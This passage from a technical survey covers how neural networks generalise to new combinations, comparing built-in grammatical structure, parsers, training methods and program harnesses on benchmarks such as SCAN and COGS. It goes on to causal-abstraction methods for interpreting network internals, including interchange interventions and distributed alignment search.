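
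*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes a related limit on long inputs. In the idealised transformers it studies, the amount of information that can pass from the first half of a text to the second grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so they cannot check whether the two halves of a long text are identical.

Writing out intermediate steps removes some of these obstacles. Once a model has written "John's mother is Helen", it only has to look up Helen's profession. But Peng and colleagues also prove that a single layer needs many more written tokens when the chain of compositions is long. Writing intermediate steps can also reduce the amount of training data needed. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to write each intermediate token, the exponent for three-step tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three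 and five steps needed similar amounts of data. It helped less when x₂ affected the output by two routes, and those networks still did not reach perfect accuracy under the training conditions that were sufficient for the simpler task.

### Why nobody can check the conditions for a large language model

One can list the components, the intermediate results and every training case for the XOR network, but not for a large language model. People use such a model to translate, summarise, write programs and judge reviews, and there is no agreed way to break all these tasks into components. Linguists disagree even about which parts of a single sentence are composed and which are memorised phrases. Li accepts that structural alignment requires prior knowledge of the task's structure, and gives the difficulty of obtaining this knowledge as one reason for not testing the theory on large, realistic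 benchmarks.

Full access to the training data would not be enough either, because checking whether a component's inputs occurred in training requires knowing what the components are. Redhardt and colleagues used artificial data for this reason. The process that generates real-world data is mostly unknown, so they leave open which real training sets would support compositional generalisation.

The theorems also assume that the network gets every training case right. Language models train on texts that often contradict one another, so much of their training has no single right answer.

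A proof would be difficult even for Potts's sentiment classifier, which has a much simpler task. One could try to show that it reuses the same internal state for "a mean apple pie" and treats all subjects alike, but this would require examining what the network computes, because the training sentences cannot establish it.

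## Building linguistic structure into networks or around them

Many researchers have tried to combine the guarantees of a hand-written grammar with the flexibility of a large network. Some build linguistic structure into the network or into the parser that produces its output. Others build it into the training or into a program that calls the network. All these systems still learn some parts from data, and their guarantees depend on which parts are learned.

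### Trees and modules in the architecture

In 2013, the best tree-structured network introduced with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank raised accuracy in classifying sentences as positive or negative from 80 to 85.4 per cent. It also handled negation unusually well, but it needed a syntactic tree for every sentence, and people had to label more than 215,000 phrases by sentiment. In 2018, BERT, which doesn't use syntactic trees, scored 94.9 per cent on the same task after pretraining on ordinary text.

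Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, judged that networks with a built-in bias towards tree structures had not yet proved useful as general language processors. He also cites a finding that when such networks learn their own trees, the trees look nothing like those linguists use.

Neural module networks go further and assemble a different network for each question. To answer "Is there an A above a B?" about a picture, one module looks for the A, another looks for the B, and a third checks whether the first is above the second. In 2019 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues trained such networks on questions of this form, using only some of the possible pairs of letters and digits, and tested them on the rest. Networks with modules connected as a tree, as in the example, answered almost all the new questions correctly, while those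 with modules connected in a chain generalised poorly.

When the network had to learn the layout, or which words each module should respond to, it often settled on an arrangement that fitted the training questions but failed on new pairs. Modules were therefore not enough without the right layout, as one would expect from Li's condition of structural alignment. Supplying the layout is easy when every question has the same form, but for ordinary language it takes a parser, which makes its own mistakes.

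Transformer Grammars, introduced by Laurent Sartran and colleagues in 2022, apply the idea to language models. The model generates the brackets of a syntax tree along with the words. When it closes a phrase such as "a mean apple pie", it compresses the phrase into one vector. When predicting later words, it can use that vector but not the separate words in the phrase. These models predicted single sentences better than comparable transformers and did better on tests of syntax. They did worse on whole documents, apparently because compressing each earlier sentence into a single vector loses details needed to predict later text.

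Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, tested models in which each word has its own small component and the grammar of a story alone determines how the components are wired together. In "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", a wire for Alice runs through both sentences, and each verb changes what the wire carries. To answer "Is Alice in the park?", the model compares the story with a statement for each possible answer and picks the closer one. Duneau built the components both as small neural networks and as quantum circuits simulated on an ordinary computer.

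The tests followed the scheme of Hupkes and colleagues. The quantum and neural models scored within 5 percentage points of each other on longer stories and on synonyms, but the quantum models scored at least 10 points higher on systematicity. The more flexible neural version fitted its training data but did no better than guessing on new combinations. The grammar had connected its components correctly for every one of those stories, but training determined what each component did, and nothing forced a component to do the same thing in a new combination.

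Duneau also examined one of the quantum models to find out why its accuracy fell on longer stories. It appeared to be sensitive to whether other people had entered the park, which has no bearing on whether Alice is there. This is the same sort of fault as in Potts's sentiment classifier, even though the quantum model is compositional by construction. But the structure made the fault easier to find, because Duneau could run fragments of a story through the model and compare the results.

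These stories contain only two types of sentence, and Duneau prepared their structures partly by hand. She limits the method to clearly compositional fragments of language because English is, in her words, "most likely, not quite compositional".

### Parsers that contain a grammar

Built-in structure has had its clearest successes in semantic parsing. The AM parser divides the work between a network and a set of fixed rules. The network predicts a fragment of meaning for each word and which words connect to each other. A fragment may have empty slots. In "the baby screamed", for example, "screamed" has a slot for whoever screams. The rules then combine the fragments. One rule, "apply", puts the baby into the slot, and another, "modify", attaches a description such as "on a tray".

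*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compares this parser with plain networks on COGS. Most of the 21 kinds of new combination in COGS only require putting a known word into a known sentence pattern, and recent networks of both types handle nearly all of these. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the three kinds that require a new sentence structure. BART is a pretrained transformer, and LeAR is another parser that builds a tree and combines meanings along it.

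| System | "The cake on the table burned" | More deeply nested clauses | Longer chains of modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Best plain network | 0 | 12 | 39 |
| AM parser | 49 | 100 | 41 |
| AM parser with word distances | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 |

BART's average over all 21 kinds was 83 per cent, which hides how badly it did on these three.

Some of the gap may come from the arbitrary numbers in COGS formulas. The AM parser avoids these numbers by predicting a graph, which a program then converts into the formula. But Weißenhorn and colleagues also had the systems predict syntax trees, which contain no such numbers. BART scored 1, 4 and 8 per cent on the same three kinds of sentence, while a parser designed to produce trees scored 84, 95 and 98. Giving BART the correct tree as part of its input did not help it with new structures.

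The parser succeeds because its rules treat a noun phrase as the same kind of unit wherever it occurs, a constraint that isn't built into a plain network.

The remaining errors show what the guarantee doesn't cover. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", the AM parser typically treated the house as the one screaming and attached the baby somewhere arbitrary. The rules combined the pieces according to the network's instructions, but those instructions were wrong. BART's typical error was odder, treating the tray as the thing the baby screamed.

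The parser's high scores also depended on extra information and training data. COGS always attaches a modifier to the nearest noun, and the parser learned this only after the researchers gave it the distances between words. It also used pretrained word vectors and a larger training set, with 100 example sentences instead of one for each word that COGS shows in a single position. With the standard training set, its overall accuracy dropped from 98.4 to 78.3 per cent and varied widely between runs, mostly because it put the wrong word into a correct structure (such as "Emma" for "Charlie").

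The AM parser has achieved high accuracy on several large collections of annotated sentences from real text, but it is less accurate on harder structures. SLOG extends COGS with 17 further kinds of new structure, including relative clauses and questions with words like "who". According to *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), the AM parser has shown the strongest structural generalisation on both benchmarks, but its accuracy on SLOG is only 70.8 per cent.

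### A grammar with a network to fall back on

The AM parser's rules come from people. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) had a program find the rules instead. The program starts with one rule for each training example and keeps replacing rules with more general ones as long as this shortens the whole description.

Suppose the examples are "walk", "run", "look" and "jump" with their actions, and "walk thrice", "run thrice" and "look thrice" with theirs. If every word and action counts as one symbol, the first four examples take 2 symbols each and the other three take 5 each (two words and three actions), for a total of 23. One rule with a slot can replace the last three:

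X thrice → X X X

This rule also takes 5 symbols, so the total falls to 13. The shorter grammar can also interpret "jump thrice", which the list could not. The actual method weighs symbols of different types differently and adds a penalty for ambiguity, but it works on the same principle.

When the grammar allows more than one analysis, a network chooses between them. When the grammar allows none, the system returns the answer of T5, a pretrained transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GeoQuery and Spider pair questions that people wrote with the matching database queries.

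| Test | T5, 220 million parameters | T5, 3 billion | Grammar alone | Grammar with the smaller T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 14.4 | 3.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 39.1 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | 54.3 | 51.6 | 41.1 | 56.6 |
| Spider, longer questions | 49.0 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Spider, new combinations | 60.9 | 69.6 | 0.5 | 60.8 |

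The grammar achieves perfect accuracy on SCAN, a dataset that was itself generated by a grammar. On new combinations in GeoQuery, it answered only 44 per cent of the questions, but 94 per cent of those answers were right. This is useful to people who rely on the system, because the system can report which answers came from the grammar. However, the 94 per cent is a result from one test and does not guarantee the same accuracy on other questions.

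On Spider, the grammar almost never produced an answer. Its rules must match the words of a question exactly, and SQL, the query language, often spreads the meaning of one phrase over several clauses. The combined system did no worse than T5 alone, but only because it relied on T5 for almost every answer.

Success on artificial language was also a poor predictor of success on real questions. A network designed for SCAN scored 20.3 per cent on SCAN's longer outputs, compared with 14.4 per cent for the smaller T5. On GeoQuery's longer queries, it scored 9.3 per cent and the smaller T5 scored 39.1 per cent.

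### Structure in the training data or the objective

Another approach is to change the training data and leave the network as it is. In 2020 Jacob Andreas proposed a simple way to recombine training examples. If two fragments occur in the same context somewhere in the data, his program substitutes one for the other in other contexts and adds the results to the training set. A network trained this way reached 87 per cent accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test.

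The swaps are safe in SCAN because every verb there behaves alike, but words in ordinary language are less uniform. If "landlord" and "apple pie" both occur in "I still remember the ...", the program could turn "What a mean landlord", labelled negative, into "What a mean apple pie" and keep the label. Training on that example would reinforce the error that Potts found.

*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (Katrapati and Shrivastava, 2025) borrows the idea of partly filled patterns from construction grammar. A program searches the training commands for patterns with open slots, like "_ around _ twice", and replaces the words in the slots with neutral markers. "Jump opposite right twice" and "look opposite left twice" then become identical inputs to the network, and the program puts the words back afterwards. An unmodified transformer trained this way scored 47.8 per cent on the "jump"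 test and about 20 per cent on a test that withholds "around right". When trained on only 39 per cent of the "jump" training data, it scored 40.7 per cent on the "jump" test.

These scores are low for a method that should make "jump twice" look exactly like "run twice". This is partly because the program finds bad patterns. "Turn around right" and "walk around right" seem to match, but their outputs differ in form, so hiding the verb removes information that the network needs. Finding the right constructions is much of the problem, even in a language of 13 words.

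Pretraining is a looser way to impart structure. Matthias Lindemann, Alexander Koller and Ivan Titov (2024) first trained a transformer to carry out artificial transformations of syntax trees, and found that it then generalised better to new structures in semantic parsing. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. With this pretraining, a model with a billion parameters needed 33 per cent fewer tokens to predict English as well as one without it, and it did better on tests of grammar. This approach needs no parser when the model is in use and puts no limit on what the model can later learn. It therefore offers no guarantees, because ordinary training can override the inductive bias it gives the network.

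The penalty that An and Du tested is more direct. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × composition error

The composition error measures how poorly a phrase's internal state follows from those of its words, and λ sets how heavily this error is penalised. The penalty improved accuracy on longer commands when the training commands contained meaningless words (p = 0.023). However, the networks were tiny. All the experiments together took about half an hour on one laptop chip, and average accuracy without the penalty was only 42 to 47 per cent.

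The penalty itself also has a problem. The state for the whole phrase is the average of the states for its two words, and the learned function that predicts it receives those same two states. As the formulas stand, the function could reach zero error by learning to take an average, whatever the states contain. The gain in accuracy may be real, but it is weak evidence that the network learned to compose meanings.

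### Programs around the network

The remaining approach uses an ordinary program for composition and the network only for small steps. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, MIRAGE. A program extracts rules from example commands and works out the order in which they apply. A small transformer, trained on random artificial grammars, receives these rules and a command and carries out a single step.

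For "jump twice and walk", the transformer first marks "jump twice" as a use of the rule for "twice". The program replaces those words with one placeholder and records what it stands for. The transformer then receives the simpler command "placeholder and walk". When nothing is left to reduce, the program expands the placeholders into actions.

MIRAGE scored over 99 per cent on every SCAN test, including the one with longer outputs. Lake and Baroni's network, which was also trained on many grammars, got every item on that test wrong. MIRAGE does better because its transformer never has to process a long command as a whole. It trained on commands with at most two levels of structure, and the program keeps giving it steps of that kind. If every step is right, the answer must be right however many levels the command has. However, the method requires rules that can be extracted, and each rule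 must have a particular word that triggers it, such as "twice".

Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to natural language with far larger models. In their best harness, the Recursive Language Model, the model writes code that inspects the stored text, splits it, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model, and combines the answers. Each call then resembles a task the model can already do, even if the whole task is new.

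One task gives the model a list of questions and asks, for instance, whether more of them have a person or a place as their answer. The list had 787 questions in training and 6,374 in the longer test. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote essentially the same program both times, which sent the questions out in batches of 20, collected the labels and counted them. The longer list needed 321 calls instead of 41. In another task, the training texts were 32,000 to 64,000 tokens long and the test texts were 2 to 4 million, 64 times as long. Training also carried over to new subjects. A model that had learned to rank tweets by having each one scored separately did the same with transcripts of conversations.

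The program counts labels without error, but a model assigns the labels. Its labels were correct 85.6 per cent of the time on the short lists and 83.7 per cent on the longer ones. At that second rate, about 1,000 of the 6,374 questions get the wrong label. The final answer may still be right if one category is much more common than the other, but it is unreliable if the two are close in number. In a task that required judging whether a candidate answer was relevant, accuracy fell from 93.4 per cent on the training texts to 83.0 per cent on the longer ones.

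Reusing a familiar plan can also do harm. Another harness, Pi, asked one assistant to count the questions in each of two categories. For a short list, the assistant answered 12 and 1, and Pi reached the right conclusion. When the list was eight times as long, the assistant gave the same counts, and Pi reached the wrong conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues put the conditions for success into a formula. If the highest possible score is 1, then

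test score ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂ − e₃

where e₁ is the average shortfall in training, e₂ measures how differently the model plans on the new task, and e₃ measures how much worse the same plan works there. If each is 0.05, the average test score is at least 0.85. This is a proof, but one has to know e₂ and e₃ to use it, and for a new kind of task somebody has to measure them.

On eight harder benchmarks, whose structure did not match the training tasks, the benefit was much smaller. Training on the short tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average score from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues got it to 58.5 with artificial practice tasks, but another language model first had to study each benchmark's separate practice data and work out a suitable way to divide the problem. A person or another model must therefore supply a plan in advance, much as Bahdanau and colleagues had to supply a layout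 to their modules.

A further experiment gave the trained model sequences of four tasks, each of which it could solve about 97.5 per cent of the time when given separately. If failures were independent, it should have completed about 90 per cent of the sequences, but in a single session it completed 55.2 per cent. Telling it to pass each new task to a fresh copy of itself lowered the figure to 47.2 per cent. After more training, in which it learned to do this, it completed 77.5 per cent.

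### Whether scale has made built-in structure unnecessary

Most large language models have no syntactic trees, modules or grammar in their design, partly for practical reasons. The trillions of tokens used in pretraining come without trees, and a parser would add errors and computation. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, whereas a network that changes shape with every sentence uses the same hardware inefficiently. No single grammar covers everything that people use such a model for. Katrapati and Shrivastava object that nobody has shown that the architectures with near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS scale beyond such benchmarks.

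The other reason is that plain networks kept improving. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building in human knowledge helps at first, but that general methods overtake it once more computing power is available. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Sentiment classification fits this pattern, as does SCAN's "jump" test, which recurrent networks failed and the pretrained T5 passed without any special design. On Spider, the most realistic of Shaw and colleagues' datasets, making T5 larger helped considerably, but adding a grammar did not help. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for added structure, accept that today's language models can solve superhuman tasks.

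T5 may have succeeded partly because it was pretrained on ordinary text, which contains "jump" in many positions. This makes the result weaker evidence of strong systematicity, but that matters less to a user, because combinations that appeared in the training data are no longer a risk.

The evidence against relying on scale alone comes from tasks where the model must go beyond the length or structure of its examples. The larger T5 did worse than the smaller one on SCAN's longer outputs and slightly worse on both GeoQuery tests. These models are old and small by current standards, but the much larger models that solved SCAN and COGS in 2022 relied on prompts that divided each problem into steps, so the structure came from the prompts rather than the network.

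Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that the two sides are less opposed than they seem. Before any further training, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 30.5 on the eight benchmarks by itself and 46.1 inside the harness. An older model of similar size could not make good use of the structure, averaging 22.6 by itself and only 15.3 inside the harness. A capable network and an external program therefore seem to depend on each other, at least on very long texts. The general-purpose structure that has lasted is a programming environment rather than a theory of syntax.

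Large networks no longer need built-in grammar to perform well on average on ordinary language, but they lack the guarantees that the grammar provided. Someone who needs a guarantee can still get one for any step that ordinary code carries out, such as counting labels or filling a slot. This would not be enough for Potts's sentiment classifier. A program could correctly divide a long review into sentences and add up the results, but it would still need a network to judge whether "She sells a mean apple pie" is praise.

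## Causal analysis of what networks compute

Potts's sentiment classifier labelled "She sells a mean apple pie" negative, and he could not determine why from its outputs alone. The classifier may have failed to represent "a mean apple pie" as praise after "she", or it may have represented the phrase correctly but not used that representation to choose the label. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by describing a network's internal computation in terms people can understand.

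*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with a network's weights can calculate every number it produces. But billions of multiplications don't help anyone understand why a label is negative. Researchers therefore look for a simple algorithm that is faithful to the network, meaning that it matches the network's internal workings as well as its outputs. They have an advantage over people who study brains, economies or the weather, because they can set any number in a network to an exact value and run it again.

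### Changing a state instead of reading it

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a probe can correctly read x + y from one of its internal states. The network may still get its answer by another route and never use that state. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, trained a transformer whose states contained the hidden variables of its task, but it did not use them. To find out whether a network uses a state, a researcher has to change the state and see what happens to the output.

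The researcher also needs a causal model to predict what should happen. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the others. For (x + y) + z, the inputs are x, y and z, the intermediate variable is s = x + y, and the output is s + z. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule.

In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from a second input. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6):

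1. Run the causal model on the source and record s, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on the base, where s would normally be 3, but set s to 9.
3. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, instead of the usual 6.

The researcher then does the same to the network. They run it on the source, record the state they suspect holds x + y, and substitute it for the corresponding state while the network processes the base. If the network now outputs 12, it agrees with the causal model. If it still outputs 6, either the later layers do not use this state or another part of the network supplies the same information. If it outputs 15, the answer for the source, the state also carries z.

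With these numbers, an output of 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a state that carries any two of the three numbers would give 12. A different source can distinguish these possibilities.

| What the swapped state carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
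| x only | 9 | 9 |
| y only | 9 | 11 |
| z only | 9 | 23 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x and z | 12 | 26 |
| y and z | 12 | 28 |
| All three | 15 | 31 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same output after the same swap. If the two agree on every possible pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check. When the inputs are sentences, researchers have to rely on a sample of pairs.

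Even perfect agreement does not show that the network has already added x and y in that state. A network that kept them there as two separate numbers, and added all three numbers only at the end, would also output 14 for the second source. The swap shows only that the state supplies x + y to the later layers.

### Correct answers without the expected structure

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that passes every behavioural test and fails some of the swaps. It computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, with two hidden units:

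h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four outputs are correct.

In the obvious causal model, one variable records whether x₁ is true, another whether x₂ is true, and the output is true if both are. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we swap the first variable. Both variables in the causal model are now true, so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ comes from the source and is 0.45, while h₂ comes from the base and is 0.5. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Each hidden unit normally gets a small contribution from the other unit's input, and the sum needs these contributions to reach 1. Of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs for each variable), six give the wrong output, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25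 per cent.

The failed swap shows that the two units cannot be recombined freely, which would matter if the network had to handle combinations it had not seen in training. It does not predict an error on any of the four inputs, because no input can produce the combination of 0.45 and 0.5.

### Training a network on swaps

Geiger and colleagues also turn the test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher decides which internal states should hold which variables of the causal model. Training then performs swaps and adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to those of the causal model. Researchers usually combine this with ordinary training on the task. In the example above, a single adjustment made all 32 swaps produce the correct output, and the four ordinary answers stayed correct.

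Li's XOR task helps explain why this could improve answers to new combinations. The training data lacked the input 100, so the network's second component had never received the hidden value for 10 together with x₃ = 0. A swap can supply this combination by taking the hidden value from a run on 101 and putting it into a run on 000. The causal model gives the answer 1, which is also the right answer for 100. The swap thus trains the network on a combination missing from the data, but only because the researcher already knew the formula.

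The first of Geiger and colleagues' three tasks uses a grid of four handwritten digits. A top left digit of 0 to 3 points to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The network has to name the digit in that position. The training data had no grids with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right, so the network saw every digit but not in every position. The table gives results on the test grids, in per cent.

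| Training method | Correct answers | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| IIT with swaps only within one position | 0.09 | 16.88 |

Multi-task training rewards the network for making each digit readable from the matching internal state, so it is like building a probe into the training. It made no difference by itself, which supports the view that a network can contain information without using it.

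The gain from IIT depended on swapping internal states between positions. For example, the state for a 2 at the top left could replace the state for the digit at the top right. These swaps trained the later layers on the combinations missing from the data, and without them IIT failed completely. Data augmentation, which swapped the digit images themselves, did almost as well, so most of the benefit on this task came from the causal model and only a little from applying it inside the network.

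In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network receives a command and a picture of a grid, and must produce the actions that bring an agent to the right object. The causal model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, and calculates how far away it is in each direction. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct on four kinds of new combination. The comparison on this task did not include data augmentation.

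| Training method | New colours | New sizes | New directions | New lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| IIT | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

Here IIT clearly helped with new sizes, and the combination of methods worked best throughout. But the network trained with the combination still got most of the new directions and lengths wrong, even though its training included swaps of the distances that determine them.

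The third task was to judge the relation between two artificial sentences, such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread", which contradict each other. In earlier work, ordinary fine-tuning of BERT had reached about 90 per cent accuracy. IIT brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100 per cent when the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but very low interchange accuracy. Someone who saw only the two networks' labels could not tell them apart, but the causal model describes the internal workings of only the one trained with IIT.

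### Finding a variable in a finished network

With IIT, the researcher can choose where each variable goes. In a network that somebody else has already trained, the variable could be anywhere, and it is often spread over neurons that also carry other information. Suppose a network stores s = x + y and z in two neurons, a and b, but in mixed form:

a = 0.6s + 0.8z

b = −0.8s + 0.6z

The later layers compute 1.4a − 0.2b, which equals s + z. For the base (1, 2, 3), a is 4.2 and b is −0.6. For the source (4, 5, 6), a is 10.2 and b is −3.6. The causal model predicts that replacing the base's s with the source's will give an output of 12. Replacing only the base's a with the source's gives 14.4, and replacing only b gives 6.6, so neither neuron holds s by itself. If the researcher undoes the mixing, replaces s = 3 with s = 9, and mixes again, a becomes 7.8, b becomes −5.4, and the output is 12.

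The mixing in this example is a rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and co-workers introduced in 2023, searches for the rotation that undoes it. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of rotated coordinates to swap. The method performs many swaps, compares the outputs with those of the causal model, and gradually adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors, without changing the network's weights. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on pairs not used in the search.

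Because DAS works on one location at a time, searching a whole model is slow. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) first record how swaps at many locations change the output, then look for locations whose pattern of effects matches that of a variable in the causal model. Applying DAS only to these locations gave similar accuracy to a full search, and took about a twentieth of the time on a multiple-choice task.

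DAS also requires an executable causal model, which limits it to tasks someone can write an algorithm for. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, noticed that the search uses only the causal model's answers, not the steps that produce them. In their method, the researcher instead supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. For example, a question about the colour of coconuts labels four colours X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. The variable is the position of the right option. If the researcher swaps in this variable from another question whose right option is fourth, the network should answer A instead of C.

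With the same data and amount of training, this method performed about as well as DAS. Researchers can also apply it to questions that no short algorithm answers. On school science questions, Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, gave the source question's answer after 94.8 per cent of swaps. When the model had got the source question wrong, the swap transferred its wrong answer 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for a search that used the correct answers as its targets. This helps anyone who wants to know what the model is doing, including when it makes mistakes.

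Other results show that these accounts are far from complete. For the carry in two-digit addition, no method exceeded 65 per cent interchange accuracy in either of the two models tested. Muratore and Mathis also tested the position variable they had found in Gemma 2 2B with different option labels. It worked perfectly with lowercase letters. When the base question used digits, however, the model followed the swapped position in fewer than half of the cases, although it answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly. The model must therefore use some additional information when the options are labelled with digits. Tests with letters alone would have supported an accurate account of the mechanism without revealing that it was incomplete for digits.

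### Predicting which answers are right

An incomplete account of what a network computes may still help to identify unreliable answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They used counterfactual simulation, which checks whether the model realises the key causal variables, and value probing, which uses the values of those variables to predict whether the output is correct.

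For the network that adds three numbers, the first method would test whether swapping the state that represents x + y changes the answer to a new sum as expected. If the answer does not change that way, the network is probably not using its usual procedure, and its answer deserves less trust. The second method would read the value of x + y from that state and use it to make a prediction.

Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by how well they ranked correct outputs above incorrect ones. Both methods did well in distribution, and out of distribution they beat methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role. The out-of-distribution result is the most practical one in this line of research, because users most need warnings about inputs unlike those already tested. The predictions are still statistical, so a user who accepts only high-scoring answers will accept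 fewer wrong ones but cannot rule them out.

### Alignments that fit almost anything

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks may store some information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the researcher may use any reversible transformation. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

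- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer can be put into a state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a sufficiently flexible transformation can identify the inputs that produced the network's internal states, compute the algorithm's output for those inputs, and select an internal state that makes the network give that output. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher was looking for in the network.

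This also happens in practice. In one experiment, language models had to continue sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The algorithm used one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With flexible transformations, Sutter and colleagues got 100 per cent interchange accuracy from untrained models with random weights.

The theorem proves only that a perfect transformation exists, not that a researcher could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call the construction an extreme form of overfitting. However, they measured the random models' accuracy on pairs that they had not used to fit the transformation, so memorised pairs cannot explain the result. Flexibility has practical limits. On another task, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent, apparently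 because the transformation was still too simple.

A better reply is to keep the transformations simple, as Muratore and Mathis do for this reason. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose as the model got better at the task. Success with a rotation is therefore more informative than success with a flexible transformation. But failure with a rotation is ambiguous, because the network may store the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

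In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare AI interpretability research to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation of a network against explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. A network with random weights is an obvious first comparison, because if a method finds the same algorithm there as in the trained network, it has not shown that training produced that algorithm.

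No transformation would be needed if individual neurons were meaningful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that they mostly are. The best-known counterexample was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' inner workings. Sutter and colleagues' results also give some reason for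 doubt, since swapping individual neurons generally gave the lowest accuracy, even in a small network that had mastered its task.

### From single variables to a grammar

In most of these studies, the researcher supplies the causal model and then checks or imposes it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes an attempt to work without a supplied model. A network disables parts of itself, observes the consequences, and learns to predict the effects of further changes. In an artificial network with a known structure, this method identified parts that could stand in for each other, but it did not reliably identify parts that work only in combination. Both kinds also cause problems for swaps. If two parts of the adding network can each supply x + y, changing only one may leave the output at 6, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the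 network does not use x + y.

Researchers also disagree about how closely a network must match a causal model to count as implementing it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, review several definitions and propose a stricter one, in which each rule of the causal model must correspond to a particular part of the network. Under the usual definitions, only the effects of interventions have to match. The stricter definition is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that mental symbols and operations correspond to physical structures. It is also closer to the grammar-level evidence that Willkomm and colleagues ask for, which requires recovering an explicit grammar from a network's states.

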